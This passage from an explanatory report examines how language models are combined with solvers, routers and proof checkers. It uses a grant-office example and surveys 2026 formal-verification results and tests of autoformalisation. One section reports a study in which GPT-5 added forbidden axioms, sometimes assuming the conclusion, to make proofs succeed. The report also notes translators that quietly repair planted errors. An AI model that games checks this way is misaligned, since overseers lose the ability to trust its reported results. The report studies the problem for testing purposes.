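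The 100 percent routing accuracy is weaker evidence. The arithmetic and algebra prompts came from one collection, the logic prompts from a second and the word problems from a third, so each kind had a recognisable style. Hand-written rules also routed every prompt correctly, and Sadhu and colleagues concede that the categories are well separated. Even for prompts like these, 100 correct decisions are compatible with an error rate of about 3 percent.

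No prompt in the test mixed the categories. A letter from Ana would contain a story, some numbers and a logic question, and the part that matters might come after the fifteenth label, outside the router's input. The test also had no reworded prompts, none that belonged to a fifth category, and none designed to cause routing errors.

Missing information is another gap, because the logic solver returns "no" for anything it can't derive. That convention is right for these test questions, but in the grant office it would turn every incomplete file into a rejection.

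When a solver can't parse a question, the system falls back on the language model, much as SSR does after a bad translation. The user gets an answer that looks like any other, but the solver hasn't verified it. Anyone who buys a system with a router or a fallback should insist that it records which path each answer took, and should ask what share of real questions reached the module. If only 60 percent did, even a perfect solver couldn't guarantee the answers to the other 40 percent.

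### Which design for which question

The original grant rule clearly suits an outside solver, because it is short, fixed and already close to a formula. The clause about caring duties would call for a mixed design like Logitext. The table gives a starting point for other kinds of question. Its last column lists what the office would still have to test, and later sections cover translation errors and solver bugs.

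| Kind of question | Design to try first | What a program can confirm | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed written rule applied to facts in a file | Outside solver | The verdict follows from the formal statements | The translation |
| A rule with terms that nobody can fully define | Mixed logical and textual constraints | The decision follows from the clause judgements | Each clause judgement, and the mark-up |
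| Listing every case that a rule allows | Outside solver, with a model to write the examples | The list is complete | Whether each example fits its case |
| A puzzle or timetable with many interlocking constraints | Outside solver, or step-by-step checking with hints if translation fails | With step checking, only that the steps don't contradict each other | Whether each step follows from the clues |
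| Arithmetic in the middle of other text | Calculator, outside or built in | The calculation | The choice of numbers and operation |
| General knowledge, with no document to rely on | Belief graph | The remaining beliefs agree with each other | Whether they are true |
| Conflicting evidence that nobody can formalise | Learned verifier | Nothing about a single answer | Accuracy on new and reworded problems |
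| A mixture of all these | Router in front of several modules | Which path each question took | Mixed, unusual and incomplete questions |

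## Letting the model reason freely and checking the result

In most of the designs so far, a module does at least part of the reasoning. An alternative is to let the language model search for an answer by any method and write out a proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects. The search can be chaotic because only the finished proof has to pass. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed much the same arrangement for planning, with a set of critics in place of the proof checker. The best evidence for this approach comes from mathematics, where AI systems solved many famous open problems in 2026.

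### Why checking can be far easier than finding

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on takes 23 attempts, ending at 83, but checking the answer takes only one multiplication, 83 × 97. Doubling the number of digits roughly squares the largest prime that might have to be tried, but makes the multiplication only about four times as long.

Proofs about computer programs can be just as lopsided. Take this short program, which starts with i = 0 and s = 0:

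while i < n: add 1 to i, then add 2i − 1 to s

It seems to compute n². For n = 5 it adds 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 and gets 25, but no number of trial runs covers every n. To prove it for all whole numbers from 0 up, we need a loop invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop has run. Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, list the three conditions it must meet. Suppose a model first guesses "s = i²", and then "s = i² and i ≤ n":

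| Condition | s = i² | s = i² and i ≤ n |
|---|---|---|
| It holds before the first round | Yes | Yes |
| If it holds before a round, it holds after it | Yes | Yes |
| When the loop stops, it implies s = n² | No | Yes |

Checking the second condition takes one line of algebra: i² + 2(i + 1) − 1 = (i + 1)². The first guess fails the third condition because the loop stops once i is no longer below n, and the guess allows i to be n + 3 at that point. The second guess rules this out. Checking either guess takes a minute, but no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program.

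Pirzada and colleagues had a language model guess and a conventional verification tool check the guesses. Each rejection went back to the model as a hint. Their best configuration, which ran an openly available model on a single machine, solved 431 of 499 problems. When the system runs out of attempts, it reports "unknown", so a wrong guess wastes time but never produces a false proof, assuming the verifier works. Some symbolic help with the search still benefited the weakest model, which solved 307 problems by itself and 342 when it also received simple facts that the verifier had already proved.

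Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, writes of proof-writing models that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. The checker does keep invalid proofs from being accepted, but hallucinations still matter a great deal to someone waiting for an answer, because the search can fail without settling the question. If a model finds no proof that Ana qualifies for the grant, the office still doesn't know whether she does. The solver described earlier would have settled her case either way.

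### The olympiad in Lean and in ordinary language

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six problems for school students, allows a rough comparison between models that reason formally and models that reason in prose.

People translated the problems into Lean by hand for Google DeepMind's 2024 entry, AlphaProof, which then searched for proofs that Lean would accept, using a network that had learned from earlier accepted proofs. It solved three problems, and a separate geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. One solution took minutes and others took up to three days, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

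In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both ran general language models on the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limit, and each solved five. No program checked the proofs. The contest's coordinators marked DeepMind's, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

The 2025 systems also had a year of general progress behind them and faced different problems, so their results don't show that Lean had been holding the models back. A better comparison is with Harmonic's system Aristotle, which proved five of the six 2025 problems in Lean, according to *Data Story · AI × Formal Verification*. The formal and informal systems therefore did equally well on the same problems, but the informal proofs needed human graders, whereas Lean could check Aristotle's.

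### What the models did and what the checkers did in 2026

Several of the 2026 results combine the two approaches. A model finds an argument in ordinary mathematical prose, and then a model rewrites it in Lean for the checker.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found in September that it can. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents had their solution after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean. Most of those 17 hours presumably went into rewriting the proof in Lean, since a proof checker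 doesn't have to search for a proof.

The Lean proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not how much of the idea came from people, which is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, making heavy use of AI. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its search after hearing about their work. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of a breakthrough prompted the effort but, according to Live Science, denies having seen the work. Even a rumour is a useful hint, because it suggests that the problem can be solved.

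The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture has a less contested history. It concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the polynomial's value when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₄ always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes it by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.04 × ½ = 0.02. x₂ also has an influence of 0.02, and x₃ has 0.01. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial has degree d and variance v, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one on most random inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential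 bit, and the quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about such inputs with exponentially fewer reads. A reader can check these four influences by hand, but the conjecture covers polynomials of every size, so only a proof can establish it.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a research system on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice while working on related problems, and Lean also accepted the final version.

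Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, did not yet understand the proof when he announced it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). His reasons for believing it anyway were that it had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through it. An earlier attempt shows why the certificate is worth having. In 2019 two mathematicians posted a 19-page proof of the same conjecture that turned out to be wrong, although Aaronson had described it as very approachable and clear in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

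### When people do the checking

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

Unlike a proof checker, an expert reader can explain why an argument works, notice that a result is already known, or object that a theorem isn't the one people cared about. A good proof can also be far easier to read than to discover. After Hao Huang proved the sensitivity conjecture, another old problem in computer science, Aaronson estimated in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* that finding the proof had been hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully understanding it.

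That proof was unusually short, and AI has begun to change the ratio. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results. On average, each took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Giving each result nine reviewers would take more than 3,300 reviews. People can now need far longer to check a proof than a model needs to find one.

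One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper too badly written to read without AI help. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, was still fairly sure of the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Many of the other results, but not all, had one too, and hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when they appeared. Without a certificate, mathematicians had to read a difficult paper or wait for a formal version.

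Models have made formal proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude formalised the theorem in Lean in 11 days, largely without help. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof runs to 129 pages and took experts months to verify. Claude's version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem had already been proved, but Claude's work removes much of the old objection that formal proofs are too laborious to write. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis Alpöge obtained from Anthropic models in November is longer still, at 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody needs to read all of a proof that long, because a checker can verify it.

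### What this implies about needing a module

These results are very strong evidence against the view that a language model needs an explicit reasoning module to reach hard conclusions. In the Navier–Stokes case, at least, the agents found the argument before Lean was used. That success also counts against the expectation, held by some in 2024, that transformers would fail at long chains of inference.

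The evidence is less clear about what the models did unaided. PSI's research system is proprietary, and Aaronson doesn't know how much it contributed compared with the model inside it. It may have used Lean's rejections to steer the search, as Pirzada and colleagues do with their verifier. Some of the models' skill may also come from verifiers used in training, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggested for earlier models. So discovery doesn't seem to require a separate component to do the reasoning, though it may well benefit from one that checks it.

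The results also provide little information about how often the models fail. OpenAI ran its agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and the September announcement covers a solution to one Millennium problem. That is a major success in mathematics, where a lab can publish the solutions and discard the failed attempts. But the grant office has to decide every application, including the ones on which the model's search failed.

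### Proving that 123 libraries don't crash

Mathematics is a favourable case because its questions are already nearly formal. Software is messier, but it is much closer to what most organisations would want to verify.

Developers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program enormous numbers of generated inputs and watching for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries, the shared components from which other programs are built. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a way to go from such tests to proofs, which Anthropic developed with a partner called Theorem. The method has three main steps:

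1. Take an existing fuzz test, which already specifies how to call the library and what counts as a failure.
2. Turn it into a formal statement: for every input below 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition that the developers wrote into the code).
3. Have Claude write a proof of that statement for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean.

The first step is clever because nobody has to write a specification from scratch. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library, across 123 libraries. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report.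 A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

Along the way, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow, a common type of security flaw, in the library libexpat. These bugs are good evidence that the proofs add something to the tests. A fuzzer tries only a sample of the possible inputs and can miss a rare combination for years, whereas a proof has to cover every input.

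The guarantee is fairly narrow. It covers only the chosen entry points and inputs below 64 MB, and it assumes a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design far less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Because the proofs concern compiled code, they don't depend on the compiler being correct, but they also don't carry over to a version compiled for x86. In early work on x86, Leip (2026) presents a machine-checked proof covering one complete Linux program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Software outside the proof can also fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory bug in the Lean runtime, the software that ran a verified compression program.

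The largest limit is that the property covers only whether the program crashes, not whether its output is right. A program for the grant office that rejected every applicant, including Ana, would meet the statement in step 2 as long as it never crashed. To prove that a program gives the right output, someone has to state what the right output is. In one case, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method conforms to RFC 1950, a published technical standard, but few programs have a standard that precise.

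### Tasks with no formal statement to check

The companies that sell verification are open about this. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs cheaper, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They point out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. (How to test whether a formal statement matches the intended one is the subject of the next section.)

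Some requirements are never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks implicit rules for how it should behave, without crashing or triggering any other failure that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A model can evidently be useful here, but its reports lack the kind of guarantee that a proof checker gave for the 123 libraries.

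For the grant office's original rule, letting a model search for proofs would be pointless, because a solver already settles every case. Free search would help more if the town had hundreds of interacting benefit rules and wanted to know whether anyone could end up poorer by taking a job. A model could search for such a person by any method. If it found one, a short program could confirm the result by applying the rules to that person with and without the job. If it found nobody, the town would still not know whether such a person existed.

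The clause about "serious caring duties" is different because the town has never defined the term. A model might argue that Ben's care for a neighbour counts as serious, but no program could accept or reject the argument. The model's success with the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that it can follow a complicated argument, but very weak evidence that it would judge which duties are serious as the town's clerks do. The office would therefore have to compare the model's judgements with the clerks' on real cases.

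## Testing the translation into formal statements

A sound solver gives wrong answers when the translation is wrong, as the misplaced brackets in the grant rule showed. It can even issue a valid certificate for a wrong answer, because the certificate covers only the formula, not the town's rule or Ana's letter.

The grant office has to translate both the rule and the letters into formal statements. Experts can take a week to review the translated rule because the office translates it only once, but the office has to translate the facts of every application, and nobody will review most of those translations. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a formal version of a customer's rules. AWS advises customers to test the rules with automatically generated cases, and to test the translation of everyday language separately with sample questions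 and answers.

### How small changes to the rule change the outcome

The misplaced brackets turned the conditions into "resident and employed, or over 65":

intended: Q ↔ R ∧ (E ∨ O) ∧ ¬G

misgrouped: Q ↔ ((R ∧ E) ∨ O) ∧ ¬G

The four facts have 16 combinations, and the formulas give different results for only two. The misgrouped formula approves a 70-year-old non-resident who doesn't already receive the grant, with or without a job. If few such people apply, the office could run the wrong formula on hundreds of old files and see no difference.

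The word "if" affects far more applicants. There are at least three ways to formalise it, and they sort the 16 combinations differently:

| How the formula treats the rule | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a complete definition ("exactly when") | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| As one way to qualify, excluding nobody | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| As one way to qualify, but excluding anyone who already receives the grant | 3 | 8 | 5 |

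Ben, the unemployed 40-year-old, is refused only under the complete definition. But all three versions approve the same three combinations, so a test set of only successful applicants would not reveal any difference between them.

### Why compiling is a weak test

Developers often report how many translations compile, which means that a system such as Lean accepts them as well formed. A file can compile without expressing the original mathematics. *Beyond Correctness*, a 2026 paper about translating research articles into Lean, describes a first run in which all five files compiled because they were empty. After the developers tightened the criterion, they got a file that defined "congruent number" as "true", and later one that had the right definition but left out the theorem.

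*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reports that a strong model in 2022 translated only 38 of 150 statements perfectly. Newer models do much better, but many translations that compile are still wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a system that got 89.5 percent of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5 percent of its translations were faithful.

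*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 everyday logic problems written in English. The models had to turn the premises into Lean axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then prove the conclusion or its negation. When each model did both steps in one pass, 87 to 99 percent of its outputs compiled, depending on the model and the instructions.

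The researchers tested whether models would distort the translation to make a proof succeed. They told the models which answer to prove, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure instead of forcing a proof. Of 124 wrong answers with compiled proofs, a judge model classified 95 as resting on a faithful translation. This is fairly reassuring about deliberate-looking tricks, though it depends on a judge that missed some errors.

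Kim and colleagues found another problem when they split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, it had assumed the conclusion. A program can detect added axioms by comparing the files from the two stages.

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms, but it made errors in the original translation that are much harder to catch. In one example, a premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The conclusion follows only with the added fact that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the same formula for both sentences, which made the proof trivial. Its final answer, "true", was correct, so scoring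 answers would not have exposed the mistake. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, also missed it.

### Five tests and what each one misses

| Test | What the tester does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | Has a solver compare the model's formula with an expert's | Wrong grouping, direction, negation or quantifier | Symbols with the wrong meaning, and errors the expert shares |
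| Paraphrase | Translates several wordings of the same text and compares the formulas | Dependence on wording, and hidden ambiguity | An error that every wording produces |
| Near miss | Changes one detail and checks that the formula, or the reviewer's verdict, changes too | Translators that write what they expect, and reviewers that approve everything | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |
| Back-translation | Turns the formula back into English and compares it with the original | Missing or added conditions | Errors that the return trip hides |
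| Consistency check | Asks a solver whether the premises can all be true together | Contradictory or impossible premises | Premises that are consistent but false |

### Comparing formulas with an expert's

Two experts should independently write formulas for a sample of sentences, then resolve any differences. A solver then checks whether each agreed formula φ is equivalent to the model's formula ψ by testing whether ¬(φ ↔ ψ) can be true. If it can, the solver returns a case where the formulas give different results. For the misgrouped grant rule, that case is the 70-year-old non-resident, and a clerk with no training in logic can say which outcome is right.

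The solver compares only symbols, not their meanings. If the model defines R as "has ever lived in the town" and the expert defines it differently, their formulas can match even though the model's translation is wrong. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" using a symbol for things that Max adores. The experts therefore have to review the glossary as well as the formulas. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the descriptions of variables the most important factor in translation accuracy. In one of its examples, the description specifies that length of service should be recorded in complete months, so that "2 years" becomes 24.

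AWS also advises against making the translation step calculate anything. If Ana's letter gives her date of birth, the model should copy the date, and an ordinary program should work out whether she is over 65.

An expert's single formula can also be too narrow, because many sentences have more than one legitimate reading. "Every student read a book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit of translation datasets that found such ambiguity in up to 48 percent of sentences. Its system uses a hand-written English grammar to derive a sentence's possible readings and accepts a model's formula if a solver proves it equivalent to any of them. On simple English from four test sets, the system's verdicts agreed with the reference answers at least 99.7 percent of the time.

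Accepting any grammatical reading is risky for a rule that will decide cases. In five of the remaining disagreements, the system accepted "no A is P" as a translation of "some A is not P", a reading that the grammar allows but speakers seldom intend. On that reading, "some applicants do not qualify" would exclude every applicant. Someone at the grant office should choose from the readings the grammar lists.

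### Rewording the text and planting errors

The tester can repeat the earlier rewording tests but compare the model's formulas instead of its answers, which shows whether the translation depends on the wording. In *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization*, Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) applied 60 fixed rules, such as changing "if … then" to "whenever", to mathematical statements. For four general models, including GPT-5.4, they report that only 19 to 56 percent of the translation pairs were equivalent.

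The researchers' figures are inconsistent. Both translations compiled in only 7 to 21 percent of the pairs, and a pair counts as different if either one fails to compile, so at most 21 percent of pairs could have been equivalent, not 56 percent. Their explanation of why the translations differed is more useful. When both translations compiled, they were usually almost identical, so rewording mostly broke the code and seldom changed its meaning. Broken code is the better failure for the grant office because the system can detect it and try again.

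Comparing repeated translations is also useful when there is no expert reference. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies this to requirements for medical devices. If several translations of one requirement disagree, the requirement may be ambiguous, and its author should rewrite it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that always groups the grant rule wrongly will produce consistent but wrong translations.

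Slightly altered problems and proofs can test whether a model translates the text as written. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, made 2,637 small edits to mathematical problems and their proofs. An edit might change the correct step "2x = 14" to "2x = 16". A faithful translation would keep the error so that Lean could reject it. The seven systems they tested often restored the original instead, especially when the edit was in the proof. In a checking system, this hides the mistake that the check is supposed to find.

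Tolmach and Klaus describe a subtler case from another benchmark. The text gave 3ˣ = 5 as a premise and wrongly gave 3ˣ⁺² as 51 instead of 45. A translation model called Kimina kept the wrong number but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false conclusion became provable. A consistency check would have caught the impossible premise.

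The grant office could create a near miss by changing the rule's residence requirement from two years to twelve. If the formula still requires two, the model is probably relying on what such rules usually contain. The office should do the same with letters, for instance by giving the age of an otherwise typical pensioner as 64.

The tester can also plant errors in the formulas to see whether the reviewers notice. *FaithSieve* (2026) gives a good starting list, including omitted or added conditions, reversed implications, changed quantifiers, and conclusions that are too weak or too strong. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) tested planted errors in formal models of games. Its Lean-based procedure rejected all 12 invalid proofs, and a separate audit flagged all six theorems that held only because their premises were impossible or there were no starting positions. But the procedure missed every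 error in the rules of the games and accepted theorems about the wrong goal. Finding those errors requires comparing the formal statements with the actual game.

### Back-translation and model judges

Back-translation lets people who can't read formulas take part in the review, but it can hide the error they need to find. In natural English, the misgrouped rule becomes "resident and employed or over 65, and not already receiving the grant", which a busy clerk would probably approve. A fixed template that prints each group of conditions as an indented list would make the mistake visible. Amazon's service uses templates for this purpose, which also prevents a language model from inventing or repairing anything during back-translation.

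Clark and Katz tested automated reviewers on 2,000 pairs of sentences and formulas. Half of the formulas were correct, and the other half had a single planted error:

| Reviewer | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One language model as judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority vote of three models | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Translation into English and back into a formula, majority of three models | 0.9% | 98.8% |
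| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |

The majority vote did worse than the best single judge because the other two models accepted almost everything. All three models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably score much higher. Stronger judges still make mistakes, as Kim and colleagues saw with Claude Opus 4.5. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which judges missed a quarter of the faulty program specifications that models had written.

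FOL-Proof's perfect score also has limited generality. Clark and Katz configured the system for each test set, partly with a language model's help, and it covers only a limited range of English. On another test set, ProofWriter, it abstained on 22 percent of the correct translations. A letter from a real applicant would be harder to parse than any sentence in these test sets.

### Checking that the text supports each premise

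A system with the right rule and a valid derivation can still approve Ana by assuming ¬G when her file doesn't mention G. The SSR system described earlier might do this. Testing the rule wouldn't reveal the error, because it is in the premises.

CPUNeSy, a system from September 2026, addresses this by controlling what a model may pass to the solver. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, describe a design that would work like this in the grant office:

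1. The model reads the file and proposes facts.
2. A program rejects any fact outside a fixed list. The model may propose R, E, O and G, or their negations, but never Q, because Q has to come from the rule.
3. A checker compares each remaining fact with the file and records the supporting evidence.
4. The system repeats the reading, and abstains if the two runs disagree.
5. A program derives the answer from the accepted facts and keeps the derivation.

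Step 2 prevents the model from assuming the conclusion, as GPT-5 did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It can't stop the model from inventing ¬G, because ¬G is on the list, so step 3 has to catch that error. Li and colleagues prove that if the checker in step 3 is sound, every accepted premise has support and every conclusion follows from the premises. For ordinary text, the checker is a language model, and it may misread a sentence in the same way as the model that proposed the fact. Li and colleagues' experiments also tested different parts of the design on different tasks.

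One experiment used ContractNLI, a set of questions about whether a contract supports a given statement, to measure the effect of checking the source. It kept the model's readings fixed and compared accepting answers when two runs agreed with also requiring those answers to pass the source check. With a DeepSeek model, the two runs agreed on 252 wrong answers. The source check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 correct answers. With ByteDance's Seed model, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones.

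Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. If a wrong grant harms the town far more than losing ten minutes of a clerk's time, even the Seed result could justify the check. But 189 of DeepSeek's wrong answers passed both checks, which is a lot for a system that attaches evidence to every premise.

The grant office can test the translation by deleting one sentence from a file and translating the file again. The fact in that sentence should disappear from the formal version. If it stays, the model is adding likely facts that the file doesn't state.

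The system can also leave something out of the translation. AWS warns that a "valid" result covers only the parts of the text that its service translated. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the formal rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. It should list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but someone has to check that list to catch the omission.

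### What Amazon measured

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service is a good case study because customers can buy it and its developers have published detailed results. It first turns a customer's policy document into formal rules. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, three language model calls each translate the question and answer into formal statements. The solver gives a verdict only if enough of the translations agree, and by default all three must.

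*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all at Amazon, evaluated the service on 563 cases from an unreleased dataset. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions. They made most of the incorrect answers mechanically, by removing a condition or reversing a claim, and acknowledge that real chatbot errors may differ. Nobody had reviewed the formal rules by hand.

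| System | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | Share of valid answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, all three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 55.0% |

The paper's headline is a "soundness" of 99.4 percent. This is not the soundness of a solver, but the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals:

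1 − 10/1,689 ≈ 0.994

An and colleagues chose this measure because their customers want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval. A system that approved nothing would score 100 percent, so they also report the share of valid answers approved. A person who has just received an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was 5.6 percent of the time. On that measure, the service was only slightly better than a 2025 language model acting as judge, which approved more than three times as many valid answers.

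AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In the paper's main test, the service's accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4 percent because it rejected most of the valid answers. A buyer should ask what the 99 percent measures.

Human review of the rules seems to help a lot. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of review raised the share of valid answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent and cut wrong approvals from two to none. The test had only 62 cases, and reviewers had set aside only about a third of them as unseen.

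### When the formula matches the text but not the intention

A translation can match a rule's wording even if that wording doesn't express what the rule's writers intended. The Ryanair policy offers a possible refund if a flight's departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the flight can claim it. Similarly, "resident for two years" in the grant rule could mean the last two years without a break, or two years in total. Testing a translation against the text can't show which reading was intended, because both fit.

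Given formulas for both readings, the solver can at least produce an example of an applicant who qualifies under one and not the other, such as someone who lived in the town for a year, moved away, and came back for another year. The office can then ask the official responsible for the rule whether that person should qualify.

The office can also test the formula against old decisions by entering the facts from a few hundred decided files by hand and running the formula on them. A mismatch could mean the formula is wrong, a clerk made a mistake, or clerks follow a custom that nobody wrote down. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a similar check for software, running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs. They cite a benchmark where formal models of real systems scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on matching the actual code. When the benchmark's developers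 asked Claude to model Etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd is based on. The result passed every check they ran but bore little resemblance to Etcd itself.

### Questions with no good translation

Some questions can't be translated faithfully into formal statements, but a language model will often produce a formula anyway. With a vague term such as "serious caring duties", it might set C to true whenever a letter mentions caring for someone, which is probably a much looser standard than the clerks use. The test set should include borderline letters that experienced clerks disagree about, and the system should refer those to a person.

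Statements about probability cause a different problem. Suppose the office's notes say "most residents over 65 are retired". Ordinary logic has "all" and "some" but not "most". If the model writes "all", the solver will derive that a 70-year-old with a job is retired. If it writes "some", nothing follows about any particular applicant. A richer formal language can handle probabilities, but then the solver returns a probability, and the town has to decide how high a probability to require.

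Exceptions are easier to formalise, but models often miss them when they appear elsewhere in a document. The Ryanair policy begins by ruling out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Much later, it allows refunds in special cases, such as when the airline denied someone boarding. Amazon's service translated both as strict rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. A solver can derive anything from contradictory premises, including either answer. The service checks for contradictions first, and it correctly reported the case as impossible and identified the two rules. Writing the exception into the general rule fixes the contradiction.

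The solver may run out of time even on a good translation. A timeout means the solver has found no answer, so the system must not treat it as a "no". Clark and Katz allow three seconds for each comparison and treat a timeout as a reason to abstain. Huang and Deng include only questions the solver decided in time, which suits their study of what happens afterwards, but a buyer also needs to know how many questions time out. An easy test is to set the time limit close to zero. Every case that needs the solver should then come back as undecided, and any refusal among them means the system is misreporting timeouts.

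### Testing whether the system abstains

For the grant rule, the office can work out exactly when the system should abstain. Each of the four facts can be true, false or missing from the file, so there are 3⁴ = 81 kinds of file. If the rule is a complete definition, the applicant qualifies in 5 of them and doesn't qualify in 49. In the other 27, the known facts don't determine whether the applicant qualifies, so the system should abstain. The office can write a few letters for each kind and compare the system's verdicts with the solver's.

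A missing fact doesn't always justify abstaining. The system should abstain if Ana's file omits whether she already receives the grant, but it should still approve her if the file omits her employment, because she is over 65. A system that guesses will fail the first case, and one that abstains whenever a fact is missing will fail the second.

The test also needs letters that contradict themselves, letters about a different benefit and letters too long to process. The system should record why it abstained, because each reason calls for a different response. AWS, for example, separately reports ambiguous translations, impossible premises, text that it couldn't translate and input that is too complex. The office could ask the applicant about a missing fact, but the town would have to fix a contradiction between two rules.

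### Reporting coverage beside accuracy

A system that may abstain needs at least two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and answered accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Their product is the share of all questions that it answers correctly:

correct overall = coverage × answered accuracy

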